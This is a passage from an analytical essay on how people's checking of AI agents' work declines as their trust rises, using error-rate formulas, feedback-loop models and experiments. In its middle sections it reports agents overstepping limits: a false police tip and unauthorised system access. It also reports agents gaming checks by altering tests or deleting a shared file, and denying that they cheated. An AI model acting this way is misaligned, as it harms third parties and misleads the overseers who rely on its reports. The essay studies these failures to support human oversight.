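The failures in the model also differ from the errors that matter most for checking. Singh and colleagues' π counts occasions when the person has to take over, which they will almost always notice. A silent error gives no practice unless somebody finds it, so an agent could have a low π and still have a worrying e. Skill in the model is the ability to do the task unaided, which should help with checking but isn't the same as the ability to check. Workers who already match or beat the AI lose no skill in the model, but this is an assumption rather than a result.

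Bauer finds that even if checking a correct output also builds skill, the required share still rises with reliability, as long as dealing with a failure teaches more. But the share can be much lower. For radiology, it drops from 92% to 67% if checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure.

Using a different model, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, find that 20% mandatory practice preserves 92% more capability than their simulation's baseline. This sounds more reassuring than the 75% but doesn't contradict it, because keeping much more skill than a baseline is a weaker goal than losing none. Park and colleagues also tested their model on school test results from 15 countries, not on programmers supervising agents. A product team couldn't justify a practice quota from either model.

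It may not make sense to preserve every skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that expects its AI to fail less often has less reason to pay for human fallback skill, and maintaining that skill also takes more practice. Letting the skill decline can then be more profitable.

Gan and Gan simulate a similar trade-off in an organisation whose staff and automated checker look for errors together, using illustrative figures rather than measurements. With a poor checker, the two catch 86.8% of errors, and the organisation has its staff practise regularly. With an excellent checker, they catch 99.3%, and the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the excellent checker first goes down, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the poor one. The organisation planned for this loss of skill, and its expected costs are still lower with the excellent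 checker. But the arrangement is a bad one if missed errors would do the most damage during an interruption.

### Whether agent design makes oversight worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and deploy agents actively degrades people's ability to supervise them. In their view, users have to pursue their own goals while also approving actions and judging risks, often from long and fast-moving records of what the agent did. Repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Extended use also weakens the critical thinking and specialist skill that oversight needs.

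Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if inattentive users approve bad work, training could reinforce it.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws its evidence from other people's studies. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show how the second assumption can fail. The same experiment gives some reason to think that interface design affects whether people notice faults as they work, because participants readily spotted faulty code when the interface exposed the failure. However, they had to get the checks to pass before they could hand over the work, so they had little choice about investigating.

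The evidence that agents erode people's ability to oversee them is much weaker. The studies of lost skill come mostly from medicine, aviation and education, and they don't follow people who supervise coding agents over months or years. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agentic tools and success at fixing silent defects. If regular use quickly ruined people's ability to check, one might expect frequent users to do worse. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had 36 participants, relied on self-reported experience and had no control over who chose to use agents, but its result doesn't support Mitchell and colleagues' argument.

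Mitchell and colleagues' claim that design in particular is to blame is even harder to establish. Parasuraman and colleagues found attention problems with a simple monitoring routine decades before anyone designed an agent's approval prompt, so some of the loss may come with any automation that leaves people free to do other things. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give similar programmers the same agent with different interfaces, then test several months later how well they find errors without its help. Gan and Gan propose a way to measure this, by linking work records to repeated tests of this skill. I think Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that current interfaces make checking harder than it needs to be, but they have not shown that those interfaces leave people less able to check.

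## How unseen errors raise trust

When a user misses an error in an agent's work, the task usually looks like a success. The agent's record can therefore seem to improve just because the user checks less. This effect is smaller when more errors come to light without a check.

### The seen error rate

Four quantities determine how many errors a user notices. The true error rate, e, and the chance that a check catches an error, d, also appear in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. The other two are v, the share of outputs the user checks, and r, the chance that an error in an unchecked output comes to light later, for example when a customer complains.

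If the user picks outputs to check at random, a share v of the errors will be in checked outputs, and the user catches a fraction d of those. The other errors, a share 1 − v, are in unchecked outputs, and a fraction r of those comes to light. The seen error rate, ê, is the share of all tasks on which the user notices an error:

ê = e[vd + (1 − v)r]

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, the user catches 80% of the errors in tasks they check, and 10% of the errors in unchecked tasks surface later. In 1,000 tasks, the agent makes 100 errors. A user who checks one task in five will check about 20 of the tasks with errors and catch 16 of those errors. Of the 80 errors in unchecked tasks, 8 surface later. The user therefore notices 24 errors, an apparent error rate of 2.4%.

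| Share checked | Caught by checking | Surface later | Seen error rate | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 8% | 92% |
| 50% | 40 | 5 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| None | 0 | 10 | 1% | 99% |

The agent's true reliability is 90% in every row. Even the user who checks everything sees a slightly flattering record, because the checks miss 20 errors. (Some of those would also surface later, but counting them would raise the 8% only to 8.2%.)

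A user can't tell from the seen error rate alone whether the agent has improved. An agent with a true error rate of 3% would also produce a seen rate of 2.4% if its user checked everything. The seen rate could even fall while the agent gets worse. If an update doubles the true error rate to 20% while the user goes from checking everything to checking one task in five, the seen rate falls from 8% to 4.8%.

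Checking less hides errors only if a check is more likely to reveal them (d) than ordinary use is (r). The formula can be rearranged as ê = e[r + v(d − r)], so if r equals d, the share checked, v, makes no difference. A program that crashes whenever anyone runs it has a high r, so its user will learn of the fault without reading the code. A security hole may have an r close to zero for years. The effect is therefore largest for errors that a careful reader would catch but nobody would come across in ordinary use.

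### Which users this misleads

A naive user counts every task without a visible error as a success. If this user checks one task in five, they think the agent is right 97.6% of the time.

People who react strongly to failures are partly protected from overtrust. In the earlier example of Guo and Yang's Beta model, each failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. With those weights, a user who checks all of the agent's work would settle at a trust level of 0.82, below the agent's true reliability of 0.90. If the same user checked only a fifth of the work, trust would settle at 0.94. In this example, trust exceeds reliability once the user checks less than about 47% of the work.

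A correcting user remembers that unchecked work provides little evidence. After 1,000 tasks and 200 checks, this user has caught 16 errors, which is 8% of the checked work. Checks catch only 80% of errors, so the user divides by 0.8 and gets the true rate of 10%. This estimate is unbiased, but the user needs five times as many tasks to gather as much evidence as someone who checks everything. After 100 tasks, the correcting user has made only 20 checks and has about a 19% chance of having found no errors.

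The correction also requires knowing d, the share of errors that the user's checks catch, and people are poor judges of how well they check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, participants were about as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed it. If the true error rate is 10% and checks catch 40% of errors, a user who believes they catch 80% will estimate an error rate of 5%.

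Most users don't check at random, which can help them. Suppose a programmer checks a fifth of the work and knows which changes look risky, so the changes they check are twice as likely as average to contain an error. The seen error rate is then 3.8% instead of 2.4%. But if the programmer treats the checked work as typical, they will estimate the agent's error rate at 20% and trust the agent too little.

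People's impressions of a system's accuracy don't exactly match the error rate they see. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with simulated systems whose accuracy stayed constant. In one, participants reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. They thought it became less accurate over time, and those who corrected the boxes by hand rated it lower than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. In the other two, the system sorted texts by topic, and participants could adjust its list of relevant words. They thought this system became more accurate, and making adjustments didn't lower their ratings.

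Honeycutt and colleagues think the contrast arises because a misplaced box is plainly wrong, while the best words for a topic are partly a matter of opinion. If they are right, people may be slower to lose trust in an agent that writes reports than in one whose mistakes are obvious. The experiments also suggest that correcting errors by hand affects people more than noting them does. A user who stops making corrections may therefore gain trust for a reason the formula doesn't include.

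### Two feedback loops in the laboratory

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes two opposing feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice from an automated aid raises trust, and people put less effort into verifying the advice. If nothing goes wrong as a result, they verify even less. In the negative loop, a failure that people notice lowers their trust and makes them check more.

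To test this, the researchers recruited 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and carried out the repair if the participant agreed. Participants could verify the diagnosis first by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also did two smaller tasks at the same time. Everyone had about four hours of training, passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, and heard a warning that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

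The aid gave half of the participants 5 correct diagnoses and the other half 20, then gave everyone a final, wrong diagnosis. In each half, some participants also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start, which made four groups of 22.

The negative loop was much stronger. In the longer sessions, participants' trust rose while the aid kept giving correct advice, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the aid's first failure. When the aid failed at the start, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure.

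An early failure also changed what people did. In the longer sessions, participants who had experienced one looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 participants with an early failure followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Trust gradually recovered after the early failure, but checking stayed almost complete, so people can regain trust in a system without checking it less.

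Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that both loops affected how much people checked, but their evidence for the positive loop is weak. Although correct advice raised trust, checking did not fall significantly over the four half-hour blocks. Among participants with no early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses, and only 3 of 22 did so after 20. If a longer run of success had made people careless, more of them should have followed the wrong advice after 20. The groups were small and the sessions lasted two hours at most, so checking could still decline over a longer period in products that people use every day.

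The simulation also made failures hard to miss. If a participant approved the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red until they found the right one, so r was close to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people respond to failures they notice, but it can't show what happens when failures stay hidden. The negative loop should be weaker in that case.

Eleven people followed the wrong advice at the end, and five of them had opened all the information that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 people who rejected the advice, only four had similar trouble remembering the readings.

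Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It lowers d while leaving v unchanged, so a product that counts clicks or opened files would record full supervision. In the running example, if d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the user still opens every output, the seen error rate falls from 8% to 4%. The user's trust could then rise even though they believe they are checking as much as ever.

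### Errors that surface late

Agents often act where their users can't easily see the consequences. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was in an automated test, making up and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

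The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among incidents that had "minimal real-world impact".

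The spam filter helped limit the harm, but it also made the error less likely to surface, because no detective followed the tip and so none had reason to complain. Even a detective who read it might have taken it for a mistake by a member of the public. The case shows that an agent's error can remain unknown for months to both the people responsible for the agent and the people it affects. It doesn't show anyone's trust rising, because nobody was supervising the agent as an ordinary user would.

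A more serious error took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later scanned about 141,000 records of such tests and found three similar incidents, but the scan left out the records of the January incident. Staff found it in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

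These cases can't be used to estimate r, because nobody reports errors that are never discovered. They do show that r depends on how long one waits. Suppose unchecked errors take 12 weeks to surface, and a new user assigns an agent 20 tasks a week without checking any. For the first 12 weeks the user will see no errors, although at an error rate of 10% about 24 of the 240 tasks will be wrong.

### Errors that look like success

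Some errors stay hidden because the agent's work passes the check its user relies on. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might alter a test so that faulty code passes. If the user checks only the test result, d is close to zero for that error, and even checking every task this way won't reveal it.

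In December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's figures for several other models, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

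In one test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

Gray Swan's rates come from scenarios built to measure cheating, so they are not error rates for everyday work. They also don't show how often a user would have noticed the cheating. But their wide range matters for trust, because an agent that cheats can look better than a more reliable one. For example, one agent might complete 90% of its tasks properly and visibly fail the other 10%, while a second completes 80% properly, visibly fails 5% and fakes 15%. A user who relies on the test results would put the second agent's success rate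 at 95% and prefer that agent.

The way people set a task can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

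### What brings trust back down

A visible failure interrupts the rise in trust, but its effect depends on how soon the next one follows. In the running example, a user who checks every task notices an error about once every 12 tasks, a user who checks one in five about once every 42, and a user who checks none about once every 100. Participants in Reichenbach and colleagues' study needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one early failure. If users of agents recover at a similar rate, trust would usually recover between visible failures for someone who checks one task in five, but not for someone who checks every task. This comparison is rough because the figure of 20 comes from one laboratory task, in which a second failure lowered trust less than the first.

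After a visible failure, people may keep checking more closely even once their trust has recovered, as they did in the spacecraft simulation. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment weakly suggested that this extra alertness can fade after a single success. Nobody has yet shown which pattern is more common among people who use agents every day.

Outside feedback raises r, because customers, colleagues and monitoring software can find errors in work that the user never checked. If it raised r from 0.1 to 0.5 in the running example, the seen error rate would fall from 8% with full checking to 5% with no checking, rather than to 1%. Such feedback affects trust only if the person who delegated the task hears about the error and can connect it to the agent. The team that lost its file might repair the damage without finding out which agent deleted it, or without telling the user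 who assigned the task.

Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to look again at its own records, as Anthropic did when preparing material for METR. Published test results such as Gray Swan's are also useful because they don't depend on how much any one user checks. But a general cheating rate is only a starting point for judging an agent on a particular company's code.

A user's own test results are more specific, and automatic tests can cover every output with little effort. These tests lower trust only if they fail when the work is wrong. Tests that the agent can't see or edit are harder to cheat, and testing what the user needs is more useful than rerunning a test the agent has already passed. Efroni measures cheating by designing tasks with ways to cheat that can be detected, because human inspection and review by another AI model can both be unreliable.

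Seeing more errors doesn't always bring users' trust to the right level. Participants in a study by Honeycutt and colleagues lost trust in the system when they corrected boxes by hand, although it was no less accurate for them than for other participants. A user who sees only an agent's failures, perhaps because they check its work only after a complaint, could trust it too little. To judge the agent's reliability, that user also needs to know how many tasks it got right.

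## The complete loop in equations, with a worked example

A user's trust affects how many errors they see, which in turn affects their trust. In a loop like this, a small change can die out or build until the user behaves quite differently. It is hard to tell which will happen without calculating trust and errors seen over many tasks. Gao and Lee (2006) did this kind of calculation in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, for plant operators who choose between automatic and manual control. Their model explains well how distrust can outlast the fault that caused it. To explain lasting overtrust, it also needs to include the decision of how much to check.

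### From belief to switching

In Gao and Lee's model, the operator has a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. Each time they can observe the automation, B moves part of the way towards its true capability, C:

new B = old B + (C − old B)/b₁

The number b₁ describes how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. If b₁ is 1, the operator learns the true capability at once. If it is 10, they close a tenth of the gap each time. When they can't observe the automation, their belief drifts back towards what they thought at the start, and a second number, b₀, sets the speed:

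new B = old B + (starting B − old B)/b₀

Trust follows belief with a delay. Gao and Lee give the old trust and the new belief equal weight, because that value had fitted Lee and Moray's earlier data:

new trust = ½ × old trust + ½ × new B + a random term

Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way. The operator's preference for automatic control is their trust minus their self-confidence. They switch to manual control only when this preference falls below −k, and return to automatic only when it rises above +k, where k is a positive threshold. Between −k and +k, they keep using their current mode.

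Suppose an operator's manual skill is 0.6 and they know it, so their self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automation's capability is normally 0.9, but a fault cuts it to 0.2. With b₁ at 2, k at 0.25 and no random term, the fault affects the operator as follows. (These values are for illustration.)

| After | Belief | Trust | Preference | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.30 | Automatic |
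| 1 faulty trial | 0.55 | 0.73 | +0.13 | Automatic |
| 2 faulty trials | 0.38 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 3 faulty trials | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.18 | Automatic |
| 4 faulty trials | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.27 | Manual |

The operator trusts the automation less than themselves after two faulty trials, but keeps using it for two more.

### Why distrust can last

If someone then repairs the fault, what happens next depends on whether the operator can see the automation working while controlling the plant by hand. Gao and Lee give an air traffic controller's radar as an example of automation that people can observe even when they aren't relying on it, and a photocopier's sorting function as an example of automation that they can observe only when they use it.

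If the operator in the example can always observe the automation, they return to it after six good trials. If they can observe it only while using it, they learn nothing more about it once they stop, and only the slow drift back to their starting belief can change their mind. With b₀ at 50 and a starting belief of 0.9, they return after about 130 trials. With a starting belief of 0.8, their preference never rises above 0.2, so they never return, however good the automation has become.

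Gao and Lee think this difference may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one, trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover after the pump improved, while in others people went back to repaired automation without delay.

People can mostly judge coding agents and driving assistance only by using them. A programmer who gives up on an agent after a bad week won't find out that the next version is better unless a colleague mentions it. This is a feedback loop too, but it leads to less delegation and too little trust.

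### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Faults affected the automatic controls in some trials and manual control in others. Some participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the rest heard meaningless noise. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how much of each trial the real and simulated operators spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

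The fit depended heavily on the threshold. Real operators usually spent all or none of a trial in automatic control. With no threshold, simulated operators switched back and forth within each trial, and the fit fell to 6% in the condition Gao and Lee used to illustrate this. When the threshold was too high, simulated operators never changed their first choice, and the fit fell to 4%.

These percentages show that the model can reproduce the pattern, but not that it would predict new operators' behaviour, because Gao and Lee fitted some of its parameters to the same data. They acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks and that a single number is a crude description of what a complex system can do.

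The experiment was also a weak test of the explanation for lasting distrust. Every trial started in automatic control, so Gao and Lee treated the automation as always observable and manual control as observable only while in use. Changing b₀ made almost no difference to the fit. The long recovery comes from a simulation that agrees with some older findings.

The model also doesn't include a separate decision about whether to check the automation. While the automation is on, the operator learns about it at the same rate however closely they monitor it, so their belief always approaches the truth. Continued use therefore corrects excessive trust, but an operator can trust the automation too little indefinitely.

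*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision maker who learns whether a machine's advice was right only if they decide to act on the task. Under some conditions, this person never works out whether the machine is better than they are, and keeps overruling it without ever fully ignoring it. They can also end up wrongly believing that the machine is better.

### A loop that settles

Adding a checking decision takes one more rule. The rules and numbers from here to the end of the discussion of longer tasks illustrate what kinds of behaviour are possible. Nobody has estimated these rules or numbers from real users.

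In the running example (e = 0.10, d = 0.8 and r = 0.1), the formula for the seen error rate becomes

ê = 0.01 + 0.07v

where v is the share of outputs the user checks. The user's trust is 1 − ê, the agent's apparent reliability. The last piece is how trust affects checking. Suppose the user checks in proportion to the errors they have been seeing, and would check everything if they saw errors in 10% of tasks:

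v = min(1, ê/0.10)

A new user starts by checking everything and sees an error rate of 8%. In the next round they check 80% of the work, which lowers the error rate they see, and the loop continues.

| Round | Share checked | Seen error rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 56% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Eventually | 33% | 3.3% | 96.7% |

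The agent is right 90% of the time throughout. The user ends up checking a third of the work and noticing 33 of every 100 errors, down from 80 at the start.

The drift stops because each fall in the seen error rate is only 70% as large as the one before. When the rate falls by 1 percentage point, this user checks 10 points less of the work, which lowers the rate by another 0.7 points. Engineers call this ratio the gain of the loop, and changes shrink each time round when the gain is below 1.

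The loop still amplifies whatever else affects checking. If a deadline makes this user check 3 percentage points less in every round than they otherwise would, the loop increases the eventual drop to 10 points, from 33% of the work to 23%. Adding the inertia from Gao and Lee's model would slow the drift without changing the final checking rate.

By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a 6-minute check saves time here only if a missed error would waste more than 75 minutes. If it would waste less, checking even a third of the work is too much, and the loop has rightly moved the user toward less checking, but for the wrong reason.

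### A loop that tips

People may not adjust their checking so smoothly. Suppose a different user checks everything as long as they see errors in at least 5% of tasks, and otherwise checks one output in ten. There are now two stable states:

- **Full checking.** The user sees an error rate of 8%. This is above 5%, so they keep checking everything.
- **Spot checking.** The user sees an error rate of 1.7%. This is below 5%, so they keep checking one output in ten.

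Two people with the same agent and the same rule can therefore supervise the agent very differently for a long time, and each can cite their own experience as a reason.

A lucky run can move a user from full checking to spot checking. How easily this happens and how long it lasts depend on how many tasks the user judges by. The table assumes that after each batch of tasks, the user decides how much of the next batch to check based only on the batch just finished.

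| Tasks in a batch | Chance per batch of dropping to spot checking | Chance per batch of returning to full checking | Long-run share of batches with spot checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 29% | 39% |
| 100 | 9% | 3% | 76% |

A user who judges by the last 20 tasks switches back and forth between full checking and barely looking, because one noticed error is enough to bring back full checking. A user who judges by the last 100 is less likely to be misled by one lucky batch. But if that does happen, they must notice five errors within 100 tasks to return to full checking, and because they are barely looking, this takes about 3,500 tasks on average. The longer memory, which usually improves judgement, can keep this user from checking more because most of the work they remember went unchecked.

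The two states also make users slow to respond when the agent changes. On average, someone who is spot checking sees 17% of the agent's errors, so the true error rate would have to rise from 10% to about 29% before they saw enough errors to check everything again. Someone who is checking everything would keep doing so until the true error rate fell below 6.25%. Between those rates, what the user does depends on what they were doing before, an effect called hysteresis.

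A strong reaction to errors isn't enough to create two states. Suppose a user follows the proportional rule but would check everything at a seen error rate of 5% instead of 10%. The gain is then 1.4, so changes grow with each pass through the loop. If this user starts by checking nothing, the errors that surface by themselves make them check 20% of the work, then 48%, then 87%, then all of it. The same loop can therefore raise checking as well as lower it. Tipping also requires a low level of checking at which the user sees too few errors to start checking more.

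### What longer tasks do to the loop

So far the user has decided only how much to check. They also decide how much to delegate, which can change how well checking works. Checking a ten-line change is easier than checking the result of an afternoon's unsupervised work. Suppose longer tasks lower d, the chance that a check catches an error, from 0.8 to 0.4 but leave the true error rate at 10%.

A user who checks everything now sees an error rate of 4%. This is below the 5% threshold, so they switch to spot checking, where they see only 1.3%. Full checking is no longer a stable state, because the user leaves it even without a lucky run. To the user, the agent seems to have halved its error rate just as they gave it harder work, which looks like a good reason to give it more.

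Longer tasks also affect the user with the proportional rule. Suppose this user moves to longer tasks once the seen error rate falls below 5%, which happens in round 4. The seen error rate then drops to 2.5% in round 5 and settles at 1.4%, with the user checking one output in seven. With short tasks, it would have settled at 3.3%, with the user checking one in three. The complete loop still settles, even though trust led to deeper autonomy, which hid more errors and so raised trust again.

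This result depends on longer tasks making errors harder to find but not much more common. If longer tasks also raised the true error rate to 12.5% or more, a user who checked everything would see an error rate of at least 5%, and full checking would remain stable. This could easily happen, because long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Better tools for reviewing the agent's work could also keep d from falling. People have the most reason to trust an agent that handles long tasks about as reliably as short ones, but such an agent is risky when its user can't review the long tasks as well.

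### When developers respond to checking

The illustration holds the agent's true error rate constant. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who influence each other. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Some users follow a rule much like the threshold rule above. They check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check with probability one in four, and return to checking every round if they find the product unsafe. Over ten rounds with a safe product, such a user makes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10.

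Users and developers each tend to copy the most successful members of their own group. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe products was too small to deter them by itself, and the outcome depended on how much effort checking took. When checking took little effort, developers made safe products. When it took moderate effort, the population cycled. Safe products made checking seem wasteful, so users checked less and developers cut corners, and then more watchful users became common again. When checking took a lot of effort, users stopped doing it, developers exploited this, and most users eventually abandoned the technology.

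The cycles add a delay to the feedback between trust and autonomy, and no individual user can see that delay. A user who stops checking while products are safe has made a sensible choice, but if enough users do so, the products may not stay safe. An important simplification is that a check in the model always reveals an unsafe product, while checks in real markets can miss errors. Bashir and colleagues also define trust as reduced monitoring, so their model can't distinguish users who believe a product is safe from users who are too busy to check.

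### When people copy each other

Users also learn how much to check by watching other people. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026, not the Biswas who worked with Erlei and Gadiraju) simulates 400 people who repeatedly face a task and choose to do it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. People who check learn whether the answer was right, while those who don't get a weaker signal that is more flattering to the AI. Each person then usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best.

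Connecting people in a network so that they could learn from each other's results made their trust more alike but left average overreliance at about 0.30. (Biswas's measure counts unchecked answers that turn out wrong, with partly wrong answers counting half.) Overreliance rose through what Biswas calls social proof, where accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive when more of a person's contacts did so in the previous round. As Biswas raised the strength of social proof from 0 to 0.6, with the same poor AI and hard tasks, the share of people who checked fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose to 0.52.

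To see when such a habit could take over suddenly, Biswas reduces the model to one equation. People either skip the check or are careful. Let u be the share who skip it, s the strength of the social pull, g the advantage of being careful, and θ how decisively people choose the better-looking option. A steady share must satisfy

u = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(su − g)))

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of θs/4. Two stable states are possible only if that slope exceeds 1, which gives Biswas's tipping condition, θs > 4. The slope plays the same role as the gain in the checking example. If it is below 1, each person who stops checking persuades, on average, less than one other person to stop, and the habit settles at a single level.

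The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because g also has to fall in the right range. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, and there are two stable states only when g is between about 0.26 and 0.34. At g = 0.30, the population settles with about 7% or about 93% of people skipping the check, depending on where it starts. If being careful is worth much more than 0.30, nearly everyone checks, and if it is worth much less, hardly anyone does.

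In the full simulation, Biswas found no hysteresis. Populations that started with low trust and with high trust reached the same final state at every strength of social pull, even when Biswas raised θ to 30. Checking still collapsed as the pull increased, but smoothly. Biswas gives three reasons. People in the simulation differ in ability and in how well they check, so they don't all reach their tipping point together. Chance events in a population of 400 blur the threshold. And g varies with each person's trust and with the difficulty of the task. The narrow range in the example above makes this explanation plausible.

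Biswas therefore expects real overreliance to build gradually, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden collapse. Similarly, a company with a thousand users like the threshold user above, each with a different threshold, might see only a slow decline in average checking, even though many of them had switched abruptly.

Biswas also tried to restore checking in a population where only 4% of people still checked. Letting people see their contacts check raised the share to 100%, weakening the social pull raised it to 17%, and making checks easier raised it to 12%. The comparison favours visible checking because Biswas gave it a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the social pull, and weaker versions only partly restored checking. Still, the results show that making checks easier may achieve little if people skip them because everyone else does.

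Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, gives a reason such habits could persist even if people see the harm. Hila models delegation with little checking as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by checking less whatever the others do, but skipped checks lower shared standards and everyone would be better off if all checked. The argument is theoretical, and it applies best where people depend on each other's work. It applies less to a programmer who has to fix their own bugs, because they suffer much of the harm from skipping a check.

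### Telling a settling loop from a tipping one

A log that shows checking falling from 100% to 80% to 66% fits a user who will settle at a third and a user who is about to stop almost entirely. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how strongly people react to the errors they see. In the checking model, the gain is

gain = e(d − r) × (change in share checked ÷ change in seen error rate)

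In the example, e(d − r) is 0.07, so the gain exceeds 1 only if people check at least about 14 percentage points less when the seen error rate falls by 1 point. For an agent with a true error rate of 2%, they would have to check about 71 points less. A more reliable agent would therefore be less likely to cause tipping if people reacted to a 1-point change in the same way for every agent. But they may well adjust what they count as a lot of errors to suit the agent.

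Researchers could measure the reaction by planting known errors in an agent's work, at different rates for different users, and recording how much each user then checks. They could also estimate d this way, because they would know how many errors each user should have found. Estimating r takes longer, because it means following unchecked work for months to learn which errors surface.

Experiments suggest that the reaction can be weak. In Reichenbach and colleagues' short spacecraft simulation, participants' checking stayed steady, which implies a gain close to zero.

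Trust has to be measured separately from checking. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Xu and Dudek that estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot partly from how often the supervisor intervenes. With a coding agent, this method could count missed errors as trust, because users who overlook a bug don't intervene, whether or not they trust the agent. Periodically asking users how many of the agent's next 100 tasks they expect to be right would avoid this problem.

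For the social version of the loop, Biswas suggests tracking how often people check each kind of task, how this changes with what they see their colleagues do, and how their trust changes after checked and unchecked work. A company could vary what colleagues see by showing only some teams how often their members review an agent's changes.

The most direct test is for hysteresis. Researchers would give one group of users an agent that makes many visible errors for a few weeks and another group an agent that makes almost none, then switch both groups to the same agent. If the two groups' checking rates converge, the loop settles. If the rates stay far apart for months, and each group still sees the error rate that its own level of checking would produce, the loop has two stable states. The researchers would also need to look at individuals, because a group in which half the users check everything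 and half check almost nothing has about the same average as one in which everyone checks about half of the agent's work.

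## What drivers do as they get used to driving assistance

Cameras inside cars have given researchers a fairly direct record of how checking changes as people get used to automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran field trials in which volunteers drove a car with partial driving automation for about a month. Many volunteers paid less attention as the weeks passed. Others were inattentive from the start, and some learned to satisfy the car's attention checks without paying more attention to the road.

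### A month with Pilot Assist

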